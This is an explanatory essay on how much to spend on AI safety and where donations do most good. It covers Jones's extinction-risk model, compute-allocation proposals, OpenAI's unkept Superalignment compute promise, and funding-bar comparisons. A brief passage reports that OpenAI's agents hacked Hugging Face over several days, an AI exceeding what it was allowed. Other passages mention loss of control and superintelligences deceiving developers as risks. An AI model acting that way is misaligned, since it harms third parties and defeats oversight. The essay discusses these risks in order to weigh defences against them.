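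In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones applies this reasoning to extinction caused by AI. He calculates that avoiding a 1% risk that AI kills everyone would be worth more than a year of American GDP, which is about $85,000 per person. He compares this with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3% and led Americans to cut back economic activity at a cost of nearly 4% of GDP. Jones argues that people accepted a large loss to avoid a risk smaller than the one many experts see in AI, though he doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount. In a survey he cites, AI researchers' median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question.

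Jones counts only the lives of people alive today. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley explain why a government might prefer to do the same. If the welfare of all future generations counts in full, almost any sacrifice by the present generation becomes worthwhile, and a democratic government can't base its policy on that. They argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already supports much more spending on preventing catastrophes.

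### Jones's model

The model describes one representative person with an income y, who divides it between consumption, c, and spending on safety, x. At the end of the first period there is a single risk of extinction, δ(x), which is smaller if the person has spent more. Someone who survives goes on to enjoy the rest of their life, worth L in utility, the economist's measure of wellbeing. The person chooses x to maximise

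u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) · β · L, where c + x = y

Here u(c) is the utility of consuming c now, and β is slightly below 1 because people give later years a little less weight. At the best choice, moving one more dollar from consumption to safety costs exactly as much as it gains:

u′(c) = −δ′(x) · β · L

The left side is the utility of the last dollar of consumption. The right side is the fall in risk that the dollar would buy, multiplied by the value of the life at stake. Now multiply both sides by x and divide them by u′(c) · c. If s is the share of income spent on safety, x/c is the same as s/(1 − s), and the condition becomes

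s/(1 − s) = η · δ · V

The first term, η, equals −δ′(x) · x/δ(x). It is the elasticity of the risk with respect to spending, or the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones thinks an elasticity of at least 0.01 is plausible, in which case 1% more spending would lower a 1% risk to 0.9999%. The second term, δ, is the size of the risk, which he sets at 1% over the next two decades. The third, V, equals βL/(u′(c) · c) and is the value of a person's remaining life measured in years of consumption. The average American consumes about $56,000 a year, so a life worth $10 million is worth about 180 years of consumption.

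Multiplying the three terms gives 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%, so the best share of income to spend is also about 1.8%. Because the terms multiply, anyone who thinks the risk is ten times smaller, or spending is ten times less effective, will get an answer about ten times smaller.

### The calibrated results

In the simple example η is a fixed number, but in practice it depends on how much people already spend. For a full solution Jones needs a formula for the risk at every level of spending, and he chooses

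δ(x) = (1 − φ) · δ₀ + φ · δ₀ · e^(−αx)

In this formula, δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the fraction of that risk that spending can remove, and α determines how fast spending removes it. To choose α, Jones asks what fraction, ξ, of the removable risk a society would eliminate by spending a year's GDP on safety.

At baseline, δ₀ is 1%, φ and ξ are both one half, and the risk arrives after ten years. Jones explained in slides from August 2025 that, under these assumptions, spending a year's GDP would lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%. The best amount to spend is then 15.8% of GDP a year. The table shows how the best amount changes when he varies one assumption at a time.

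| Assumption | Best spending, % of GDP a year | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2 | 1.20% |
| Money can remove 20% of the risk | 5.9 | 0.93% |
| Money can remove 80% of the risk | 20.8 | 0.39% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 80% of the removable risk | 12.5 | 0.57% |
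| Life worth $5 million | 8.3 | 0.78% |
| Life worth $15 million | 20.2 | 0.62% |
| Risk arrives after 5 years | 16.9 | 0.78% |
| Risk arrives after 20 years | 10.2 | 0.62% |
| People also value one future generation | 29.5 | 0.56% |

The best amount to spend on reducing AI risk falls if spending is much less effective than in the baseline case, because the money then achieves little. It also falls if spending is much more effective, because a smaller sum then removes most of the risk that spending can remove.

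If spending works badly enough, the best amount is zero, and Jones derives a test for when this is so. At baseline, the loss that spending could prevent is worth 0.6 of a year's GDP, which is half (φ) of a 1% risk multiplied by a remaining life worth about 120 years of consumption. (The figure is 120 instead of 180 because of discounting and because people will be ten years older when the risk arrives.) Spending nothing is best if the product of ξ, the number of years and this loss is less than 1. At baseline the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. It would be 0.6 if φ or ξ were five times smaller, and 0.3 if the risk were 0.1%, so in each of these cases people should spend nothing.

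Jones also ran 10 million simulations, drawing each uncertain value at random from a range. For example, the risk ranged from 0% to 2% and ξ from 0 to 0.99. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. When the risk could be as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7% and the share of runs where it was zero fell to 13%.

The simulations don't measure how effective safety spending is, because Jones had no data from which to estimate ξ and assumed its range. The parameter is also hard to apply to real decisions, because it describes the effect of devoting a whole year's output to AI safety, while actual funders are spending the first few thousandths of a percent. Their money could be far more effective than his baseline if it pays for the best available work, or it could achieve almost nothing. Jones told Gilson (2026), who interviewed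 him for Stanford's business school, that he couldn't give an exact figure for how much to spend.

### A problem with the ten-year period

The calibrated percentages in the March 2025 version of the paper are hard to reconcile with Jones's assumptions. Spending 15.8% of GDP in each of ten years would cost 1.58 years' GDP, or about $134,000 per person. It would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth about $33,000 per person at $10 million a life, so people would pay about four times what the protection is worth to them.

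The discrepancy seems to come from the length of the period. The risk formula assumes ten years of spending, but the condition for the best choice measures the value of life in single years of consumption, so it counts only one year of the sacrifice. Counting all ten years lowers the result of Jones's test from 3 to 0.3, and the best amount at baseline becomes zero. The August slides support the same conclusion more directly, because cutting the risk from 1% to 0.75% is worth $25,000 per person, which is less than a year's GDP per person of $85,000. In the simple example, the figure falls from 1.8% to 0.18% if the spending goes on for ten years.

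A theorem about information security spending, published by Gordon and Loeb in 2002 and described in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), supports the correction. Under broad assumptions about how protection works, the best amount to spend never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss, and it is often much less. The same limit applies to Jones's formula for the risk. At his baseline, the loss that spending could prevent is worth 0.6 of a year's GDP, so the best amount to spend is at most about 0.22 of a year's GDP, or 2.2% of GDP a year for ten years, however effective the spending is.

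Spending can still be justified after the correction, but the case for it depends much more on the size of the risk. With Jones's other baseline values, some spending becomes worthwhile once the risk is above about 2.4%. At 5%, the lower of the two survey medians, the corrected equation gives spending of about 8% of GDP a year. At 1%, spending would have to be more than twice as effective as he assumed for even the first dollar to be worthwhile. Many more of his simulations would therefore result in zero spending. This undermines his claim that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most scenarios. Jones kept that claim in the abstract when the paper became a book chapter.

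### A planner who can buy complete safety

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, get even larger numbers by asking a different question. They imagine a planner who acts in humanity's interest after AI has taken over all important decisions. If the AI shares human aims and keeps sharing them, the economy permanently grows much faster than it does today. If it doesn't, humanity goes extinct, either immediately or later. Growiec and Prettner calculate what share of consumption the planner would give up to guarantee the good outcome.

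In the low-risk case, there is a 1% chance of immediate extinction and, if people survive that, a 1% chance of extinction 50 years later. The planner would still give up between 12% and 98% of consumption every year, depending on how fast the economy grows and how much the planner discounts later years. With growth of 30% a year and a discount rate of 3%, the share is 25%. If the chance of immediate extinction were 10%, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption.

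Jones's model and Growiec and Prettner's differ first in what spending achieves. Growiec and Prettner assume that the planner's spending is certain to remove the whole risk, so their model needs no counterpart to η or ξ. In Jones's model, half the risk remains however much people spend. Growiec and Prettner's 10% therefore measures how much the danger matters to the planner, and it can't serve as a budget without an estimate of what the spending would achieve.

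They also value different lives. Jones's representative person cares about the few decades they have left. The planner cares about humanity's entire future, which becomes very valuable if consumption grows by 30% a year. For a single immediate risk p, the share the planner would pay works out as

1 − e^(−p · (ln C₀ + g/ρ))

where C₀ is consumption today as a multiple of the minimum needed to survive, g is the growth rate and ρ is the discount rate. Faster growth raises the payment because there is more to lose. It also makes the payment easier to afford, since the planner pays out of the income of a world that AI has already made richer. Ten per cent of that income is a different thing from 10% of what people earn now.

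The published results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the minimum needed for survival (C₀ ≈ 47,000), which would put that minimum at roughly a dollar a year for an average American. A more realistic minimum would lower the payment. For an immediate risk of 1%, with 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, the formula gives 19%. It would give 14% if people today consumed only 100 times the minimum. That share is still large, so the unrealistic minimum isn't the main reason the results are high.

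The third difference is how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Growiec and Prettner calculate the payments using logarithmic utility, in which getting richer always adds a worthwhile amount. Jones assumes the benefit shrinks faster. Growiec and Prettner think Jones's assumption is more realistic, but under it their planner would give up nearly all consumption or refuse to build the AI at all.

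They conclude that underinvestment in AI safety is "colossal". Their model gives good grounds for taking small risks seriously, but it can't show that more money would reduce those risks. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) questions a more basic assumption in studies of this kind, that a misaligned superintelligence would harm people.

### Rules of thumb for AI companies

A company can't decide what share of GDP goes to safety, so proposals for companies have used shares of research budgets or of computing power (compute). Yoshua Bengio and co-authors published the best-known proposal in *Science* in 2024. Gan (2026) reports in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that they called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

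Gan calculates from Anthropic's stock market filing that at least 73% of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers, mainly research, developing models, internal use and free users. Spending a third of that on safety would come to about $2.2 billion in six months, more than all the main outside funders together expect to give in the whole year. Anthropic estimates that about 6% of its research compute went to safety in one week of 2026, though it relied on approximate labels for the work.

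A fixed share is easy to state and to compare between companies. But it stays the same whether the risk is 0.1% or 10%, and whether or not the next safety experiment is promising. It also encourages companies to describe more of their ordinary work as safety research. For example, they could count work on making a model follow instructions reliably, which helps both safety and sales.

OpenAI's experience shows how hard it is to hold a company to a promised share of its resources. In 2023, OpenAI promised its alignment team, known as Superalignment, 20% of the compute it had secured by that July, spread over four years. It disbanded the team in May 2024 after both of the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI never kept the promise. They said its leadership repeatedly refused the team's requests for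 graphics processors, the chips used to train and run AI, even though the team was using far less than 20%. Tech Brew cites a later New Yorker report that the team got only about 1% or 2%, on the oldest hardware.

These accounts rely largely on unnamed sources, but the wording of the promise would have caused trouble anyway. One person quoted by Quartz said OpenAI had never settled whether it meant 20% in each of the four years or 5% a year. The promise also covered only compute secured by mid-2023. If a company's compute doubles every six months, 20% of the original amount is 5% of the total a year later. For outsiders to be able to check such a promise, it would need to specify the total, the dates and what counts as safety work.

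The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, avoids these problems by not setting a share for safety. The companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment and to let independent auditors check their controls.

### Who should give up the compute

A company that does more safety research has less compute for something else. In a November 2026 working paper, Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks whether the company should take the extra compute for safety from customers or from capability research, the work of making models more powerful. The paper's numbers come from a single assumed scenario, based on one by the AI Futures Project's forecasters. They illustrate how the choice works and aren't estimates of the actual risk.

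In the scenario, one company takes 18 months to go from AI that can automate coding to AI that outperforms the best human experts. It uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 45% for customers and 5% for safety. If it continues this way, there is a 75% chance that people permanently lose control of AI. A regulator wants to lower that chance without reducing the services customers would otherwise get during the 18 months by more than 11.5%, or delaying any stage of progress by more than a year.

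If the compute comes from customers, progress continues on schedule, but they get less service in the meantime. If it comes from capability research, progress slows, which gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability. But the company also spends longer at each dangerous level, and customers wait longer for the finished system. Halving the compute for capability research would add about four months to the 18 months.

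Whether it is better to take compute from customers or from research depends mostly on whether customers can use the research chips once the race is over. If they can use them straight away, they benefit a lot from finishing sooner. Taking compute from customers then lowers Gan's measure of cumulative danger by 0.084 per unit of service lost, compared with 0.062 for taking it from research. If customers can't use the extra chips, delay harms them little, and the figure for research rises to 0.111. The two sources are equally good when customers end up with 63.5% of the compute.

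That threshold depends on the assumptions. If capability research starts with more than 64% of the compute, or if its speed depends only weakly on compute, it should give up some of its share even when customers could use every chip. Anthropic may be above 64%, since at least 73% of its compute spending goes to things other than paying customers. Gan concludes from those figures that extra safety compute should come from slowing capability research. But the 73% includes free users and internal use, so research's true share could be below 64%.

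In Gan's model, a regulator can lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 58% by raising safety's share of compute from 5% to about 15% throughout, using compute that would otherwise serve customers. Doing most of the safety work early lowers the chance to 51% for the same loss of service. Safety then starts with more than a third of the compute and is back at 5% by the time the AI is halfway to the final level. Early work takes less away from customers because the company has less compute and weaker models to offer them, and what researchers learn can protect against all later dangers.

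These reductions depend on how much safety research achieves, which Gan, like Jones, has to assume. He sets its productivity so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%, and he acknowledges that this makes safety research productive. If safety research taught researchers nothing, moving compute to it from capability research would make things worse in his model, because the company would spend longer in danger.

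### Why a large willingness to pay doesn't settle the budget

In his August 2025 slides, Jones called it "straightforward" to justify spending a third of 1% of GDP, or $100 billion a year. That is about $280 a year for each American. At $10 million a life, ten years of this spending would pay for itself if it lowered the risk of extinction by about 0.03 percentage points, for example from 1% to 0.97%. At Jones's baseline effectiveness, however, it would lower the risk by only about 0.01 points.

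The $1.85 billion that funders expect to give in 2026 would have to reduce the risk by much less to be worth its cost. Even if Americans paid all of it and only American lives counted, it would need to lower the risk by about one in two million. Many people would guess that it does, but no one could observe a change that small. A donor also has to compare the next grant with other good uses of the money, which is a stricter test than whether the field's total spending is worth its cost.

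A much larger budget would also need people to spend it well. A budget of $100 billion a year would be about 54 times what funders expect to give in 2026, and roughly $90 million for each of the 1,100 people in McAleese's 2025 count. The Future of Humanity Institute had trouble spending £13.3 million. Companies could spend much of the money on compute, but compute is only useful to researchers who have experiments worth running. Some could go to training researchers and setting up new organisations, though the benefits might come too late if dangerous systems arrive within a few years.

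Delay or regulation might reduce the risk more cheaply than research. The Covid comparison suggests this, because Americans "spent" 4% of GDP mainly by shopping, travelling and working less. The closest equivalent for AI would be to build or release powerful systems more slowly and accept the lost income. Jones lists slowing down and concentrating on narrow uses, such as medical research, among the measures economists should study.

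The case for delaying advanced AI depends on what benefits people would miss. In an earlier model, Jones asked how large a one-time risk of extinction people should accept in return for economic growth of 10% a year. The answer was 33% with logarithmic utility, but 2% or less if extra consumption loses value faster. Even in the latter case, people should accept a risk of about 25% if AI also halved death rates, because most of them would otherwise die sooner of something else. A post on the EA Forum, *‘The AI Dilemma’*, extends this model by letting people pause deployment to work on safety. It also allows the economy to grow without advanced AI, which weakens the case for accepting high risks. In Growiec and Prettner's model, a planner with what they consider realistic preferences would build transformative AI only if the immediate risk of extinction were below 0.28%.

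A slowdown can also fail to make anyone safer. If one company waits, a less careful rival may overtake it, which is why Gan limits delays to a year. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* also mentions research in which faster technological progress lowers total risk by bringing safety technology sooner. Delay and research are partly complementary, since extra time is most useful when researchers have the money and compute to learn from it.

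Companies are unlikely to choose the right combination by themselves. An AI company bears only a small part of the harm if its system causes a catastrophe, so it has reason to spend less on safety than society would want. Jones suggests taxing graphics processors and using the revenue to fund safety research. The tax would also make capability research more expensive, which would probably slow progress. The government would still have to find research worth funding, and if it couldn't, most of the benefit would come from slower progress.

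## Whether the next donation does more good here than elsewhere

Even if the world spends too little on AI safety, a donor may do more good by giving to something else. The choice depends on marginal value, the good that the next dollar does, which can be far below the average if earlier donors have already funded the best work. Donors in this field usually estimate marginal value by scoring a cause on its importance, tractability and neglectedness, as Karnofsky did for AI in 2016.

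### The three-factor method

The careers charity 80,000 Hours, with help from staff at the Future of Humanity Institute, turned these tests into a formula. In 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, the value of an extra dollar is the product of three ratios, for importance, tractability and neglectedness:

good done / extra dollar = (good done / % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved / % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources / extra dollar)

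The percentages cancel and leave good done per dollar.

Importance is the good that would come from solving the whole problem. Researchers can measure it in years of healthy life or in the chance of human extinction, but to convert one into the other they must judge how much future people matter. For AI, the main input is an estimate of the probability of catastrophe, such as the 5% or 10% medians from surveys of AI researchers.

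Tractability is the fraction of the remaining problem that people would solve if they doubled their efforts. Donors can estimate this for malaria from the results of earlier programmes, but for AI safety they have to rely on judgement, ideally that of several experts. Jones assumed that 1% more spending lowers the risk by 0.01%, which means that doubling spending would solve about 0.7% of the problem, but he had no data to support this assumption either.

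The remaining factor, neglectedness, is the only one that anyone can count. 80,000 Hours counts only work aimed directly at the problem. Companies also make their models more reliable for commercial reasons, which lowers tractability because some of the easy gains have already been made.

This method is easy to misuse, even by accident, because the definition of the problem has to stay the same in all three ratios. A donor who counts the benefit of preventing every AI catastrophe, but only the money spent on one research technique, will make that technique look much better than it is.

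Coefficient Giving uses the same criteria more loosely. Its *Strategic Cause Selection* explains that the organization now gives more weight to importance than it did a decade ago and somewhat less to tractability, because causes that look hopeless at first can become tractable within a few years.

### Why a crowded field makes the next dollar worth less

Owen Cotton-Barratt argued in an essay for the Future of Humanity Institute that in a field with many separate problems, results tend to grow with the logarithm of the resources invested. Suppose a field has ten problems that cost about $1 million each to solve, ten that cost $10 million and ten that cost $100 million, all equally useful to solve. The first group costs $10 million in total, the second $100 million and the third $1 billion, so each group brings the same benefit as the one before it for ten times the money.

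If S is total spending and k is a constant for the field, the results G and the value of the next dollar are

G(S) = a + k · ln S

G′(S) = k / S

The value of the next dollar is therefore inversely proportional to total spending. Doubling the total always adds the same amount of value, k · ln 2, so tractability stays constant as a field grows, and the decline in the next dollar's value comes entirely from the fall in neglectedness.

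AI safety funders gave about $0.57 billion in 2025 and expect to give $1.85 billion in 2026. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 0.31, so on this model the next dollar in 2026 does about 31% as much good as it would have done in 2025.

That estimate uses annual spending, as 80,000 Hours does. But research results last, so the total invested over the years may be a better measure. By November 2026, Manifund's Trace database had recorded $3.5 billion in AI safety funding across all years. The cumulative total roughly doubled in 2026 if that figure already included all of the year's $1.85 billion, or will rise by about half if it included none. The value of the next dollar would therefore fall only to between a half and two-thirds of its earlier level.

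Returns in a young field may also diminish more slowly than a logarithm implies. Cotton-Barratt cites Roland Wagner-Döbler, who compared the number of leading contributors in a field with the total number. Wagner-Döbler found a logarithmic relationship in mature fields and a square-root relationship in new ones. If returns follow a square root, the rise in annual funding would leave the next dollar worth about 56% of its 2025 value, though counting leading researchers is a crude way to measure progress.

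All these calculations hold the set of opportunities fixed. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) argues that this set has grown, because better AI gives researchers new tools and has drawn more qualified people into the field. In the formula, this means a larger k. To cancel out the effect of the rise in annual spending, k would have to more than triple within a year, which seems unlikely, but a smaller increase could offset much of that effect.

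### When the logarithm fails

Cotton-Barratt derived his rule by assuming that the difficulty of a field's problems varies smoothly over a wide range and that no single discovery is much more valuable than the rest. These assumptions don't hold everywhere, and he expects the rule to work worst at the very beginning and end of a field.

Later donations can do more good than earlier ones when a project has to reach a threshold. A campaign for an AI law may achieve nothing until it has persuaded a majority of legislators, so the dollars that win the last few votes are worth far more than the earlier ones. Some research projects are also hard to divide. If an experiment requires training a large model, half the budget may not produce half the result.

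AI safety as a whole could have this property. *Against neglectedness*, an essay on the EA Forum, objects to using the three-factor method for causes in which work does little good until someone combines it all. If people can only control a superintelligence with a complete solution, a half-finished one might save nobody. A donation would then do good only by making it more likely that the solution is finished in time.

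New causes can also have economies of scale. *A cause can be too neglected* points out that the first organisation in an area must build its knowledge from scratch with staff who are all beginners. AI safety, with at least 1,100 people, is mostly past this stage, but a new research agenda within it may not be.

*Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact?* argues that a neglected cause isn't always the better choice, even where returns diminish. On the logarithmic model, the next donation does more good in a cause with five times the funding of another if its scaling constant k is ten times as large.

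Some people would drop neglectedness altogether. *tlevin's quick takes*, on the EA Forum, describes it as merely a clue to tractability and recommends looking directly at what additional money would do. The world spends more than $2 trillion a year on scientific research, yet Open Philanthropy found protein design work that went on to win a Nobel Prize. Others replied that every neglected field is part of a crowded one, and that a donor needs to know who else is likely to pay. Neglectedness is useful for comparing broad causes, but a donor with proposals to read can learn more from those, provided the donor also finds out whether someone else would fund them.

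### Funding bars

A funder that has chosen its causes still needs a rule for when to stop giving to each one. Many use a funding bar, the lowest expected value per dollar at which they will make a grant. Open Philanthropy first set its bar at the value of cash transfers to people in extreme poverty, because these did a lot of good and could absorb almost any amount of money.

Coefficient Giving's current bar for global health is higher. Its *Cost-Effectiveness* defines one unit of value as the benefit of giving $1 to someone who earns $50,000 a year, and counts a year of healthy life as about 100,000 units. The funder aims for at least 2,000 units per dollar, or roughly a year of healthy life for every $50. It gives no equivalent figure for AI safety.

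A funder raises its bar for grants when it finds better opportunities and lowers it when it has more money. In August 2024, GiveWell required its top charities to do at least eight times as much good per dollar as cash transfers. It also lowers its bar when it expects more funding. Ideally, the last dollar given to each cause does the same amount of good, because otherwise a funder could do more good by moving money between causes.

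Coefficient Giving expects to keep turning down good AI safety proposals even as it passes $1 billion in 2026, because it wants to prioritize its most important bets. Yet it says in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* that funders receive no promising applications for most of the activities they would like to support. A donor who can find or create a promising project in one of these neglected areas may do much more good than one who adds to an already large budget.

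Donors can use the global health bar to compare AI safety with other causes while counting only people alive today. Suppose that 8 billion people have an average of 40 healthy years left, or 320 billion years in total. At $50 per healthy year, $1 million spent on global health buys 20,000 healthy years. To do equally well, $1 million spent on AI safety would have to lower the chance of human extinction by 1 in 16 million.

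Whether the next donation does more good in AI safety than elsewhere depends on the size of the risk and on tractability. The table applies the logarithmic model at $1.85 billion a year and shows the value of the next dollar as a multiple of the global health bar. A value below 1 means the money would do more good in global health.

| Share of the risk that doubling the spending removes | 1% risk of extinction | 5% risk | 10% risk |
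|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 1% | 1.2 | 6 | 12 |
| 10% | 12 | 62 | 125 |

At the 2025 level of funding, every figure would be about three times higher. The table leaves out future generations and catastrophes that people survive, and counting either would favour AI safety. It also leaves out the chance that a grant makes things worse, which would count against AI safety. The figures depend heavily on the left-hand column, for which nobody has good evidence.

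### Hits-based giving

Such estimates are averages over very different outcomes. In *Hits-Based Giving*, Coefficient Giving says it would value a $1 million grant that was certain to prevent 500 deaths the same as one with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. It expects a few great successes to account for a disproportionate share of the good it does. In the 2016 essay that introduced the idea at Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky was willing to support work that was more than 90% likely to fail, if the expected value was high enough.

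Karnofsky's main evidence was historical. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for the agricultural research behind the Green Revolution, which people credit with saving more than a billion lives, and Katharine McCormick funded early work on the contraceptive pill. One such success could make up for many failures. He acknowledged the risk of survivorship bias, since people remember successes and forget failures, but he thought there had been few comparable philanthropists to choose from.

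He also thought foundations were well placed to take these risks because they don't have to make a profit or please voters. He concluded that a funder shouldn't insist on strong evidence or expert agreement before making a grant, since an idea with both has probably found money already. He admitted that a funder who works this way will often look overconfident and underinformed, and sometimes will be.

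Hits-based giving suits AI safety, where experiments can't show in advance that a research agenda will prevent a catastrophe. But it also makes poor judgement hard to detect. A funder with a 5% success rate and one with no successes at all may look the same for years. One writer on the EA Forum was interested enough in the real success rate to offer $1,500 for a study of it, in *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*

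Coefficient Giving now sounds more cautious than Karnofsky did in 2016. It suspects that its models are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic, and that failed bets can have real costs. It thinks this can be a practical reason to favour a safer grant even when a riskier one has a high expected value on paper. The disappointments it lists include advocacy for pandemic preparedness after Covid-19, which mostly did not lead to the proposed government funding.

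Hits-based giving is also hard to reconcile with the logarithmic rule, which assumes that no discovery is much more valuable than the others. If a few successes account for most of the value, total results will rise in jumps rather than smoothly. The rule can then describe only what a donor should expect before anyone knows which projects will succeed.

### Do outside donors get two to five times the value?

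In October 2025 Coefficient Giving tried to attract other donors with the unusually specific claim that it could typically recommend grants it believed were "2-5x as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety funding". Good Ventures is Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation.

This claim compares recommended grants with the last and least valuable ones that Good Ventures makes, so it doesn't apply to every donation from an outsider. Coefficient Giving published reasons for the figure but no calculation. It offered the advice to people giving at least $250,000 a year.

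One reason is that Good Ventures declines some grants that its advisers consider outstanding. For example, certain conservative groups might do useful work on AI policy but be a poor fit for the foundation. If Good Ventures won't make the best of these grants at all, they can easily do several times as much good as its marginal grant.

Many grantees also want only a minority of their money to come from a single source. Coefficient Giving says that $1 from another donor can therefore unlock about $1 from Good Ventures. Good Ventures would probably have spent that dollar on something else, so the match adds only the difference in value between the two grants. Suppose Good Ventures' marginal grant produces 1 unit of value per dollar and the grantee produces v. The outside donor's dollar then adds v directly and v − 1 by moving Good Ventures' dollar, for a total of 2v − 1. The match adds nothing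 if the grantee is only as good as the marginal grant, but if the grantee is twice as good, the outside dollar produces 3 units of value.

Outside donors can also correct a large funder's mistakes. Coefficient Giving admits it was slow to see that technical safety research had become more valuable, and is glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund was already funding some of this research.

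Its last reason, that the field is underfunded, doesn't support the multiplier, because it applies equally to Good Ventures' own money. Coefficient Giving estimated that climate philanthropy, at $9–15 billion in 2023, was about 20 times as large as AI safety philanthropy in 2024. The same climate figure is only five to eight times the $1.85 billion expected for AI safety in 2026.

The multiplier has probably shrunk since 2025 too. By Manifund's figures, Coefficient Giving's own funding rises about two and a half times in 2026, while everyone else's rises more than fivefold, from about $160 million to $850 million. If outside money was valuable because it was scarce, the logarithmic model suggests that its advantage has roughly halved. Some groups will still struggle to raise money, since funding varies widely between them.

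Tax rules create another gap of this kind. American donors can deduct gifts to ordinary charities, but not gifts to political campaigns or many advocacy groups. tlevin calculates that a San Francisco resident earning $500,000, whose employer matches donations, can turn $10,000 of after-tax income into about $34,800 for a charity. Donors without a match lose less by making gifts they can't deduct. Because most donors prefer deductible gifts, tlevin expects many of the best remaining opportunities to be non-deductible.

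### Karnofsky's critique of the Singularity Institute

In 2012 Karnofsky, who later directed more money to AI safety than anyone else had, made the best-known early case against giving to it. The Singularity Institute's plan for a safe AI was a system that would pursue a carefully specified goal on humanity's behalf. Karnofsky argued that this was very dangerous, because a small error in the goal could be disastrous. He thought developers could instead build "tools" that worked out answers and left people to act on them, much as a map program suggests a route. He also saw little evidence in the institute's record that it was the right group to solve such a hard problem.

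The institute's defenders replied that tools wouldn't remain tools, because a system that acts by itself is more useful. They have turned out to be largely right about this. Companies now sell AI agents that carry out long tasks on computers, and in 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, over several days. Coefficient Giving mentions the incident in its account of Redwood Research's work.

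By 2016, conversations with researchers and the prospect of transformative AI within 20 years had changed Karnofsky's mind more about the cause than about the institute. Most of the money Open Philanthropy had given for AI risk by that autumn went to Russell's centre at Berkeley, but the institute later received large grants too. Karnofsky's objection to weak organisations still applies to any donor choosing between grantees. One funder's change of mind is also limited evidence about the cause, especially because Karnofsky has since joined Anthropic (in 2025, according to the biography *Holden Karnofsky*).

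### Tiny probabilities and vast stakes

Some arguments for funding AI safety multiply a tiny chance of success by the value of all the people who might ever live. Philosophers use the term fanaticism for the view that any probability, however small, can justify a gift if the prize is large enough. A donor who held this view would have to give money to a stranger who promised a large enough miracle.

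The usual reply, that the probability of an AI catastrophe isn't tiny, is true of the 5% or 10% in the surveys. But it answers only part of the objection, because the chance that a particular donation prevents the catastrophe is very small. In the middle of the table above, with a 5% risk and 1% removed by a doubling, $1 million lowers the risk by about 1 in 2.6 million.

Each person has only a small effect on many shared projects, such as elections, but few people call voting fanatical. Counting only people alive today, the field's $1.85 billion in spending, taken as a whole, would have to lower the risk of extinction by about 1 in 8,600 to match the global health bar. That is about 200 times stricter than the test based on what Americans would pay for their own safety, but it doesn't rely on a tiny probability or an astronomical number of future lives.

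The objection is more serious for donors who would give even if they thought the whole field had one chance in a billion of helping. At such odds, they could hardly tell whether the work was more likely to reduce the risk or to increase it, for example by helping to build more capable systems.

### Present harms

Many critics think the money should go to people who are suffering now. Some want to help people harmed by existing AI, such as those denied a loan or a job by a faulty algorithm or defrauded by criminals using faked voices. Others would spend the money on fighting global poverty and disease. Both groups object to diverting money and attention from a known danger to a speculative one.

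The best argument for this view is the quality of the evidence. After a 2019 study found lead in Bangladeshi turmeric, the authorities acted, and a follow-up found that blood lead levels had fallen by roughly 30%, according to Coefficient Giving. No one can show that an AI safety grant has reduced the risk of catastrophe by a comparable amount. If models of speculative grants tend to be too optimistic, a grant calculated to be worth six times the global health bar may actually do less good than one whose effects are well measured.

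Defenders of AI safety answer that a catastrophe would also kill people alive today, so the work isn't only for future generations. Some of it, such as securing models against misuse, also helps with present harms. But other work, such as preventing a superintelligence from deceiving its developers, doesn't help someone rejected by a biased hiring program.

A large funder doesn't have to settle the question. Coefficient Giving divides its money between several broad views of how to do good, and in 2026 it is increasing its giving to AI safety, global health and farm animal welfare. Small donors can't easily do the same and may have to decide how much weight to put on measured results.

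### Doubts that superintelligence is near

If superintelligence is a century away, or impossible, much of today's safety research may be useless. The law of logarithmic returns gives a reason to expect slower progress toward superintelligence. Cotton-Barratt points out that under this law, a field whose resources grow exponentially makes only steady progress, because each advance takes more resources than the last. New drug approvals in the United States have followed this pattern, rising roughly in a straight line while spending grew exponentially.

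Steady progress could still produce dangerous systems, and AI that does research would add to the resources available for AI research. Some dangers also don't depend on superintelligence. Coefficient Giving cites a survey in which specialists and skilled forecasters estimated that the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic would rise fivefold by 2028 if AI matched top virologists on certain tests. AI systems reached some of those abilities within months.

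Coefficient Giving believes that most of its AI work would be worth doing even if transformative AI took much longer to arrive. This is plausible for training researchers or developing ways to test models, but less plausible for projects designed around the next two or three years. A separate team plans for that short period, while the organization's other AI teams spread their grants across a range of possible arrival dates.

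A sceptic can include these doubts in the calculation. Someone who sees a 10% chance that superintelligence arrives soon, a 5% risk if it does, and no danger otherwise should use an overall risk of 0.5%. If doubling the field's spending would remove 1% of that risk, the next dollar is worth about 0.6 times the global health bar, so that donor would do more good by giving to global health.

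## When to spend

Donors can give their money now, or invest it and give a larger sum later. Waiting also gives researchers time to learn which dangers matter most. But transformative AI might arrive before the money is spent, and some research takes years to produce results, however much funding it has.

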